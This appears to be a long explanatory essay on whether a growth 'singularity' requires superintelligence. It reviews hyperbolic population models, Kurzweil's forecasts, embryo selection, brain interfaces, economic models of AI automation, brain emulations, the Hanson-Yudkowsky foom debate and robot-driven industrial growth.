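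The ancient figures may be too unreliable to settle the question. Kremer and Hanson relied on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, in a passage Roodman quotes, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer's table puts world population in the year 1 at 170 million, while von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million. The output series add little independent evidence, because their values before 1800 are mostly population figures multiplied by a subsistence income.

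Ben Garfinkel tested the hyperbolic account in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found that population figures up to 1700 could not rule out plain exponential growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new kind of growth.

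Progress can accelerate without improved minds. Farming and industry both raised the growth rate enormously, and people with ordinary human brains developed both.

### Richer people, fewer children

The loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer's fuller model explains why this was likely to happen eventually. People can have children only so fast. While technology improved slowly, population kept up with it and nearly everyone stayed poor. As inventions came faster, output began to grow faster than population, and income per person rose. Higher incomes at first meant more surviving children, but beyond a certain level they meant fewer, because parents' time became more valuable and parents spent more on educating each child. Rising incomes therefore slowed population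 growth, and with it the acceleration, without famine or overcrowding.

This change from high birth and death rates to low ones is called the demographic transition. To replace itself, a population needs slightly more than two children per woman on average. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy.

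### The cancelled singularity

Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 post, *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, that humanity had been on course for a human-driven singularity in the mathematical sense, with growth heading for infinity in the twenty-first century. That changed when greater wealth stopped leading to population growth. AI could restore the feedback loop, because a company that can run AI researchers on computers can turn money into more researchers. Solomonoff's equations describe much the same loop, with cheaper computers in place of population growth.

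The date in Alexander's title is too early for population size, which stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve into the 1990s, but it fits the growth rate better. In 1960 the curve implied growth of about 1.5% a year, while the real population was growing by about 2%. This faster growth built a lead that lasted for decades after growth had stopped accelerating. To stay on the curve in 2025, population would have had to grow by 53% a year.

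Economic growth slowed too. A passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, puts it at about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% after the world economy had doubled three more times. Before then, growth had normally sped up over three doublings.

Falling birth rates can't fully explain the slowdown. A child born in 1970 would not have started doing research until the 1990s, so a drop in births around 1970 can't account for a slowdown that began before then. Population also kept rising, reaching about 2.7 times its 1960 level by 2025, so under Kremer's simple model technology should now be improving about 2.7 times as fast as in 1960. Jones had already objected, in work that Kremer discusses, that productivity growth was flat or falling in the decades after the Second World War.

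Jones proposed a more general equation for technology, which Kremer took up:

dA/dt = g × p × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps with the next invention. The simple model sets φ to 1. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of people produce progress at a falling percentage rate, which is one sense in which ideas get harder to find.

A lower φ would not have stopped the ancient feedback loop. Suppose φ is 0, so that each inventor adds the same absolute amount however advanced technology already is, and α is two thirds. The population growth rate then rises with p^(2/3) instead of p. Population still grows faster than exponentially, because it grows quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of improving technology by a given percentage.

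Once births stop responding to wealth, the growth rate of technology depends heavily on φ. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology's percentage growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ) instead of continuing to rise. If population stops growing, that rate falls towards zero. So Alexander is right that the change in births removed the main source of acceleration, though it probably did not cause the whole slowdown.

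### When the population shrinks

Economists long assumed that the world's population would level off. Jones asked what happens if it falls instead, as present birth rates in rich countries imply. Suppose the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people, and that number falls by a fixed percentage every year. Then the growth rate of knowledge falls by the same percentage every year, and all future growth adds up to a finite amount:

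final income / present income = e^(growth rate now / rate of population decline)

If income per person is now growing by 1% a year and population is shrinking by 1% a year, people would never become more than e, or about 2.7, times as rich as they are today. If ideas also get harder to find, at rates that Jones takes from studies of research productivity, the limit would be only 60% to 90% above present income. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

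Jones offers this as a neglected possibility, not a forecast, and names several ways to avoid it. AI might produce enough ideas to make up for the smaller population. Medicine might cut death rates so far that population grows despite few births. Groups that have large families might become a larger share of the population.

Governments could also try to raise birth rates, but even a successful policy would take decades to add any scientists. It would also have to keep working as people grew richer. A single rise in the birth rate would speed up growth, but the kind of acceleration seen in the past requires each increase in wealth to lead to a further increase in population.

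A quicker way to get more human researchers is to train more of the people already alive. Many people who could do research have never had the schooling or the money for it. A country that raises the share of researchers from one person in a thousand to one in a hundred gets ten times as many with the same population. The share cannot keep rising tenfold, because other work still needs doing and the share cannot exceed the whole population. As that limit approaches, human research can keep accelerating only if each researcher gets more done.

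## The case for better tools and enhanced humans

A researcher can get more done with better tools or with a better mind. Kurzweil expects people to gain both. He argues that tools have been speeding up progress since the Stone Age, and that people will soon merge with their tools and become more intelligent.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces the methods that create the next, so the next comes sooner. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and built them by hand. Later engineers designed new computers using existing ones, which worked out many of the details.

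Progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. As one method nears its limit, investors turn to possible successors, and one of them often has a small market already. *Celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a collection of Kurzweil's essays, gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking them until they could not make a tube any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced tubes in computers. In Kurzweil's view, many successive S-curves make one long exponential.

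Kurzweil tested this on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, comparing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. The time this number took to double fell from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s and one year by 2001. He attributes the acceleration to people spending more on computing as it gets cheaper, which speeds up the next improvement.

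He also claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every decade gives just under 15,000 years, so the doublings would have to get quicker to reach 20,000. This claim is much weaker than the one about computing, because progress has no unit and any estimate of its rate depends on which inventions someone counts.

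Like Solomonoff, Kurzweil has to assume that engineers will find a successor each time. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 calculations per second, roughly his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost $1,599 when it came out in 2022, performs about 3 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second, a few per cent of the forecast. Computing kept getting cheaper, but not at the accelerating rate he predicted. In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil described "the same shift in exponential terms every year for 81 years", which is ordinary exponential growth.

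### An equation without infinity

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises exponentially.

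He reached the same result by a second route, from the value of networks. In a network of n users, every user benefits, and he takes the benefit to each to be proportional to log n. The whole network is then worth n log n. He rejects the better-known figure of n², because doubling the size of the Internet makes it more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. Adding this effect to the growth of knowledge gives:

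dW/dt = W + W ln W

The first term soon matters little. Dropping it, and writing A for the level of technology and k for the pace, gives Ord's example of growth that outruns every exponential without becoming vertical:

dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is k log A. That rate is also the speed at which log A increases. So log A increases in proportion to itself, which means that it grows exponentially:

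A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is doubly exponential growth. Log A doubles at regular intervals, and each doubling squares A. If A starts at 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. But because log A grows exponentially, it is finite at every date, and so is A.

Kurzweil preferred this curve to a hyperbola, partly because he thought it fitted the data and also because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy. The second reason also counts against his curve, since squaring 10 seven times gives 10^128, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He accepts that physical limits will matter within a couple of centuries, so his equation, like a hyperbola, can describe only part of the future.

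Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the futurist sense to mean a phase when growth looks almost vertical to people living then, although every rate stays finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, not to the infinite point at the centre.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil does not think people with ordinary brains could keep up with this growth. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would find ways to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they were thinking a million times faster, they could do a century's work in an hour.

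So Kurzweil's spike needs minds greater than ours, but he differs from Good over whose minds they would be. He expects people to add nonbiological intelligence to their brains until it does nearly all of their thinking. He still calls the result human because people built the machines and based them on human brains.

Ray Kurzweil has hardly changed his forecast. In 2024 he still predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people could not tell its conversation from a human's, and that the singularity would come in 2045. In a TED talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he said that nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels, would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. The Hungarian site itmania.hu (2026) reported in September that he still expected the merger of humans and machines to multiply human intelligence up to a millionfold by 2045.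 That month he became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery (Oreskovic, 2026).

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Kurzweil's current view of AI: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He sees AI as people expanding who they are. The article also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Kurzweil has shared this worry, arguing in one essay that replacing his brain bit by bit would have the same result as copying it and destroying the original, which would be the end of him. But the body replaces its own matter all the time, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

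Technology would advance just as fast even if the enhanced scientists were no longer the same people. Schneider's objection bears on whether anyone should want the merger and whether the resulting progress should be called "human-driven."

### Intelligence amplification

In his 1993 essay, Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for making people more capable, and he counted every improvement in finding or sharing information as a small case of it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

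Many people also find human enhancement more comforting, because someone who is getting smarter might find the singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, doubted that an abrupt and extreme version of enhancement would be "especially safe", because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He had worried in 1993 that amplified individuals would become a sinister elite. In conference notes from 2005, he credited the argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who pointed out that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage, while a machine designed from scratch need not. Gannis added that if people were going to become gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

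Vinge wanted researchers to work on amplification in public and wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it. He hoped it would help researchers keep up with events near the runaway, but he did not expect it to slow the runaway.

Whether amplification produces a spike depends on how much each round adds, how long it takes, and whether it makes the next round bigger or quicker.

### Choosing and editing embryos

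In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest prediction.

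| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | under 130 |

The first four figures assume that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would have a predicted IQ about 11.5 points above the couple's average (1.54 × 7.5). The benefit of extra embryos shrinks quickly, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about 7 points.

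A spread of 7.5 IQ points requires an almost perfect predictor. If the predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the true genetic differences, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall to about 3.5 points. Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors available then. Two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were nevertheless offering parents IQ predictions for their embryos, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025.

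Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle raise intelligence more than choosing among a couple's existing embryos. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and geneticists often know only roughly where in the DNA the variant causing an effect is. Preventive, a company that announced $30 million in funding in 2025 to study embryo editing, says its aim is to prevent disease.

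A small average gain in IQ can still matter for science because it has the largest proportional effect at the extremes. If everyone gained 11.5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 in a thousand to about 13 in a thousand. But only about one American baby in 40 is born through IVF. If only those babies gained 11.5 points, the number of Americans above 145 would rise by about a fifth. If they gained 2.5 points, it would rise by about 2%.

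Each round of genetic enhancement takes a human generation. A child conceived in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2055, ten years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The gains accumulate because enhanced parents pass on their genes, but each round adds IQ points rather than multiplying the previous gain. Enhanced children might become geneticists who improve the method, but they would have to grow up first.

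Shulman and Bostrom considered shortening the wait between generations through iterated embryo selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. This might fit several generations of selection into a few years, because nobody would have to grow up in between. Biologists have not yet done this with human cells. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from skin cells. After fertilization, about 9% reached the stage at which IVF clinics transfer embryos, and those had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the technique worked, the people born from the final embryos would still have to grow up before they could do research.

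### Wiring the brain

A brain interface could help people who are already adults. Vinge suggested that an interface carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. The best results so far have been in people who have lost an ability. In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

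That was a huge gain for her, but a healthy person with the same implant would do better to talk. A faster link might not help much either. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate from tasks such as typing and memorizing that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. Vinge's optic connection would deliver information 100,000 times faster than people think and act, but a screen can already show them more than they can read.

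Kurzweil answers that machines should do some of the thinking. He wants electronic intelligence to work alongside neurons in billions of places, rather than connect to the brain through "one thin pipe." Nobody has built anything close to this for a person. Vinge saw how hard it would be to add such connections to a fully developed brain, and suggested experiments on animal embryos in which the brain would develop around the electrodes. Using this method in people would again mean waiting for a child to grow up.

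New implants take years to design and test because every version has to be safe for patients. But unlike genetic gains, the gains from implants could compound, because engineers could keep improving the electronics, perhaps with help from their own enhanced brains. Vinge paraphrases the science fiction writer David Brin, who imagined a computer acting as an extra layer of the brain while the organic part supplied the desires and goals. Most of the improvement in such a hybrid would come from the machine.

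### People, networks and software

Better software can reach millions of researchers within weeks, without surgery or waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Vinge saw the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought it was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification. He also proposed software that would let a group focus on a shared problem without its members' egos getting in the way.

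Connecting more people cannot continue for long. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. By Kurzweil's n log n rule, connecting everyone else would increase the network's value by about 39%, but only once. Vinge noted in 2010 that the human side stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

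Further acceleration would therefore have to come from the software. People with good programs write better programs, so the gains compound, and each round of improvement can be short. But the person may contribute less each time. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one such tournament in 2005, beating grandmasters who also had computers, according to former world champion Garry Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). The amateurs were better at deciding which machine to trust and what to ask it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

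### One generation against fifty models

If a human generation takes 25 years and a new AI model takes six months, 50 models fit into one human generation, or between 40 and 60 if a generation takes 20 to 30 years. Six months is towards the quick end, since Ord expects many AI feedback loops to take months or years per round.

If genetic enhancement doubled people's research ability every 25-year generation, AI models released every six months could match it by improving only 1.4% per model, since 1.014^50 is about 2. Improvements of 5% per model would multiply ability more than elevenfold in the same 25 years. Even if each model took two years, 5.7% per model would match the doubling.

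The comparison does not prove that AI will keep improving at any of these rates, and AI starts from a different level of ability. But AI gets fifty rounds of improvement in the time genetic enhancement takes to complete one, so enhancement would struggle to produce a spike in progress even if it gained more per round. To keep pace, each generation would have to improve by a huge amount, or AI would have to nearly stop improving.

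### Does augmentation lead back to machines?

Broderick thought that augmented brains would lead back to self-improving machines. He is clearly right about electronic augmentation. If the machine part of a hybrid mind doubles in ability every year and the biological part stays the same, the machine part soon does nearly all the thinking, and the person is then using a self-improving machine.

Genetic enhancement, by contrast, does not require a machine that designs machines. People could in principle select embryos for centuries and become far more intelligent without AI, but they would have to choose not to build it. A generation of unusually able scientists would probably include unusually able AI researchers, who would have 25 years to work before the next generation was ready. Applied to biology, Broderick's claim is therefore only a prediction about what clever people would do, and it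 could prove wrong in a world that had banned advanced AI.

### When a person directs the AI

Kurzweil's side can reply that progress would remain human-driven however much of the work the tools did, because people build the AI, choose the problem, judge the results and decide what to try next. A biologist who makes a discovery with a microscope still made the discovery, and on this view so did a scientist who makes one with an AI.

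That works while the person's choices take skill and affect the result, but it works less well when the person only names a goal. A patron who commissions a painting picks the subject and can refuse to pay, but the painter makes the picture. Someone who asks an AI for a cure for a disease, waits, and receives one is in the patron's position.

One way to tell whether people or machines are driving research is to imagine adding more skilled people without changing the AI. If research goes much faster, human work is still driving it. If only adding more AI speeds it up, machines are doing the research and people are directing it. Chess has moved from the first case to the second since 2005, and other fields could do so at different times.

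The test can mislead when people act as inspectors. Suppose an AI produces a hundred good designs a day, but a company requires its engineers to approve each one and they can check only two a day. Hiring more engineers would speed up the work, even though waiting for their approval is what slows it down. So it also matters what would happen if the company dropped the rule. The engineers were contributing something if the designs got worse without their approval, but they were only slowing the work if the designs stayed just as good and arrived fifty times faster. The company might still have excellent reasons to keep the rule, but progress would then be limited by how fast people can review designs.

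## The case for many human-level machine workers

A company whose engineers cannot check designs fast enough could give that job to machines too. The machines would only need to be about as good at it as the engineers and available to buy.

On this view, a singularity requires only machines that can replace human labour and whose numbers their owners can increase by spending money. The machines need not be superintelligent or able to rewrite themselves.

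### Turning money into workers

An economy can reinvest its output in more factories, trucks and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that labour is the only input of comparable importance that reinvestment cannot increase. Human-level machines would remove this limit because factories could build more workers. This would restore the old loop in which people produced ideas, ideas produced wealth, and wealth supported more people, except that the added workers would be machines.

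The simplest version of the loop needs no new ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do every job. If each machine can build one new machine a year and the owners reinvest everything, a million machines become two million after one year and four million after two, which is exponential growth. If the machines improve so that each can build two in the second year, the two million become six million, and the growth rate rises.

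Erdil and Besiroglu add research to the loop. In their model, output is A × K^m, where A is again the level of technology and K is the number of machines. If m is 1, doubling the number of machines doubles output. The value of m is lower when land or another input is scarce.

Research raises A, but with diminishing returns. For the American economy, they take the returns to research, r, to be about 0.32, from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that rate, doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by only about 25%. But if research effort grows along with the machines, and we ignore the delay before it pays off, the number of machines follows the standard growth equation:

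dK/dt ∝ K^(m + r)

Growth is hyperbolic when the exponent, m + r, is above 1. Since r is 0.32, the exponent is 1.32 when m is 1, and growth accelerates whenever m is above 0.68. As in the old population loop, ideas can get much harder to find without ending the acceleration.

### How much must machines take over?

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* how automating different parts of the economy affects growth. If machines make all the goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite. If machines do all the research, output can become infinite at a finite date. In their basic model, this can happen only if φ in Jones's equation (how much existing technology helps with the next invention) is above 0.

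They also found that machines might not have to take over everything. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, b the share of research tasks, and σ the strength of technology's effect on output. Growth is singular if:

[σ/(1 − a)] × [b/(1 − φ)] > 1

If a, b and φ are all one half, σ only has to be above one half. A lower φ makes the condition harder to meet. With σ at 1 and φ at about −2.1, the value that corresponds to r = 0.32, machines would have to do about 76% of both kinds of task.

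Jones later noted on his own copy of the paper that one step in the proof was wrong. He credits Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof, and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, so the result stands. A more serious weakness is the assumption that plenty of work on one task can always partly make up for a shortage on another. If it can't, the tasks that are hard to automate hold back everything else.

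Aghion and colleagues also modelled the classic case of an AI that improves itself until its intelligence becomes infinite. Output would not necessarily become infinite too, because producing goods also requires physical work. The superintelligence would have to find ways to make that work far more productive. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In these models, an economic spike does not require superintelligence, and superintelligence may not be enough to cause one.

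### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as economic growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. To test whether this could happen without any new technology, they estimated the cost of a machine worker. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and software becomes as efficient as a brain, the hardware for one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow explosively.

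The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^16 operations per second, each worker would cost $150,000, and by their formula the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If hardware prices fell at the rate they cite, the cost would drop to about $9,400 in ten years. Robot bodies would cost extra. They also calculated that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force, so many more chips would be needed first.

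They then considered nine objections.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains tempt every country to allow it | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | Even a slow transition would probably take 30 to 40 years | Unlikely |
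| Owners cannot trust AI to do as they want | People would have to keep a large share of the work | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past statistics show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too hard | More workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output could still rise a thousandfold | Very unlikely |
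| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither let money buy a substitute for workers in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far from them | Very unlikely |

Despite these ratings, Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do nearly all human work, the chance of explosive growth this century is only about 50%, because several unlikely obstacles add up. Five independent obstacles, each with a 13% chance of preventing it, would be enough to lower the chance to about 50%, although Erdil and Besiroglu expect the obstacles to be related.

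Their reply on resources is stronger than the table suggests, because a scarce resource can slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines do all the work and land and other natural resources earn 5% of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth settles at 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when machines earn only a third of income. Growth then stays at 20%, so the spike would be the jump from about 1.5% to that rate.

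One difficulty is that machine workers, unlike human workers, aren't consumers. When the human population doubles, the economy can double just by producing twice as much of the same things, because there are twice as many people to consume them. If the added workers are machines, human consumption can grow explosively only if each person consumes far more. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this might be harder without new kinds of products, but reply that most people could become many times richer just by living as the wealthiest do now.

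### Copies of human minds

Hanson has developed this case further than anyone, at first with simple equations. In his 2001 model, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, machines first take the jobs that suit them best and eventually do most jobs. Economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve, so the economy would double about every two years instead of every 16 or 17.

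His later work concerns brain emulations. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell handles signals, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would behave as that person would, without anyone having to understand intelligence or design a mind. Neuroscientists are a long way from doing this. The complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

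Hanson thinks it hardly matters that a copied brain is only as intelligent as the original. A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but an emulated lawyer can be copied as quickly as a file, and the copy keeps the original's training. Employers would copy the few hundred most productive people and run the copies faster than biological brains wherever the speed was worth the cost.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that an economy of emulations might double every month or so, mostly because the number of emulations would grow. A monthly doubling multiplies output about 4,000-fold in a year. He expects typical emulations to think about a thousand times as fast as people, so a month would feel like 83 years to them. Growth that looked explosive to biological humans would therefore seem slower to the emulations than today's growth seems to us.

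The monthly figure is far less certain than the mechanism because it relies partly on the size of earlier jumps in growth, and Hanson had only two or three jumps to work from.

### One system or a whole economy?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated advanced AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. They held a live debate on the same themes at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011, according to the LessWrong page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff, and the collected posts include one by Hanson called "Emulations Go Foom". Both thought machines could transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen.

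Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could get ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, because a system that became good at improving itself would need little outside help. He pointed out that fairly small differences in brain design gave humans an overwhelming advantage over chimpanzees, and that humans did not gain this advantage by trading with them.

Hanson expected growth to spread through the whole economy. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and no single team can produce them all, so a team that traded with others would usually beat one that tried to do everything itself. Competitors also copy a team's work, hire away its staff and buy its product.

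History gives Hanson some support. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. However, nobody then could make a thousand copies of the best engineer overnight and keep them all in one building, as an owner of machine workers might.

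The disagreement is about whether AI progress comes mainly from a few deep insights, which a small group could find and keep to itself, or from a great many modest improvements. Modern AI systems learned from the writing of millions of people and run on chips from a worldwide supply chain, which looks more like Hanson's account. But a single general program now does work that he expected would require many specialised programs.

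### Ordinary jobs before research

Good and Yudkowsky expected a spike to begin with research. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that ordinary work matters more. By their estimate, research and development caused only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988 (0.4 percentage points out of 1.9% a year), while extra equipment for each worker accounted for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would earn most of its money outside research.

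These shares probably understate the importance of research. Without new inventions, a worker who already has plenty of equipment gains little from more of it. Erdil and Barnett accept that growth needs new technology in the long run. Their argument is stronger once machines replace workers, because each new piece of equipment can then have a machine to operate it.

They also expected AI to take over many routine jobs before it could do a researcher's whole job. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks on a standard list for medical scientists needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples, using microscopes and directing studies. Mathematics and software research need no laboratory, so AI may be able to do a researcher's whole job in those fields before it takes over many routine jobs. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*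 that by August 2026, AI had produced original proofs for long-standing open problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Meanwhile, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

### Robots that build robots

An economy that ran entirely on machines would need physical as well as cognitive labor. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, describes how physical production could accelerate in three stages.

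At first, AI would direct human workers through phones or other devices. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from making ordinary workers more like the best ones, threefold from better management, and nearly twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. A network of mines, factories and machines would do this together, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Finally, machines might become extremely small, because small things are quicker to build.

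Davidson and Hadshar estimated how fast the robots could multiply by comparing what American manufacturing produces with the equipment it uses. In 2022 the sector had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Running factories day and night under expert AI direction might cut that to a year or less.

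They checked this against the price of a robot. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six $40,000-a-year labourers would pay for itself in five months. But making more robots eventually requires new factories, which would be prohibitively expensive to build in a few weeks. After adjusting for this, they again arrived at about a year. However, their appendix gives "a few years" in one place, and the world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double, so even the first estimate is uncertain.

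If the number of robots doubled every year, growth would only be exponential. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories gain experience, and guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison with animals is weak because the machines would also have to make microchips.

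The same reasoning applies to AI's own hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates about an 80% chance that robots building chip factories could sustain accelerating AI progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number of new robots they can build, so any improvement in their design is enough to make growth accelerate. Each round of growth would be slow at first because a chip factory takes years to build.

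Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start after an intelligence explosion has begun, so their account does not show that human-level machines would be enough. Binder's account is stronger evidence that they would be, because he assumes no new technology and no self-improvement to superintelligence. He used government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if robots supplied the labour. Physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption.

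*The AI Industrial Explosion* is a longer series on the same calculation. The growth rates in its second part imply a doubling every 15 months if factories keep their present schedules, or every 10 to 11 months if they run around the clock. According to the fourth part, energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

Today's economy cannot grow like this because new factories would have no one to staff them, so people sensibly consume about four fifths of what they produce. The change would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. He also predicts a rush for machine tools and construction workers, with prices of physical goods rising before they fall.

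If technology stayed fixed, the economy in Binder's calculation would settle into exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. It would still double every year or so instead of every few decades, without any mind above the human level. The calculation depends on AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says that current systems are not close to that.

### Is a crowd a superintelligence?

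Critics can object that this case still depends on superintelligence, because enough fast human-level machine workers would together amount to one. Ten million machine minds, each as able as a good scientist but thinking a hundred times as fast as people do, would do a billion years' worth of scientific work in one year.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a human-like mind that runs much faster a "speed superintelligence", and a large group that far outperforms anything existing today a "collective superintelligence". Hanson's emulations and Binder's robot economy both involve superintelligence if the word covers groups, but neither does if it means one mind that far exceeds the best humans. The machines are the same under either definition, so to this extent the dispute is about how to define superintelligence.

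Under the broad meaning of superintelligence, humanity might already count as one, because the world's scientists together can do far more than any one person. The claim that only a superintelligence can cause a spike would then rule out almost nothing. Bostrom avoids this problem by comparing groups with what exists today, but a hunter-gatherer could have used the same test to call modern civilisation superintelligent.

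"Self-improvement" can also be read broadly. An emulation might never modify its own mind but still help design a faster computer for its next copy. Under Ord's broad definition, that could count as recursive self-improvement.

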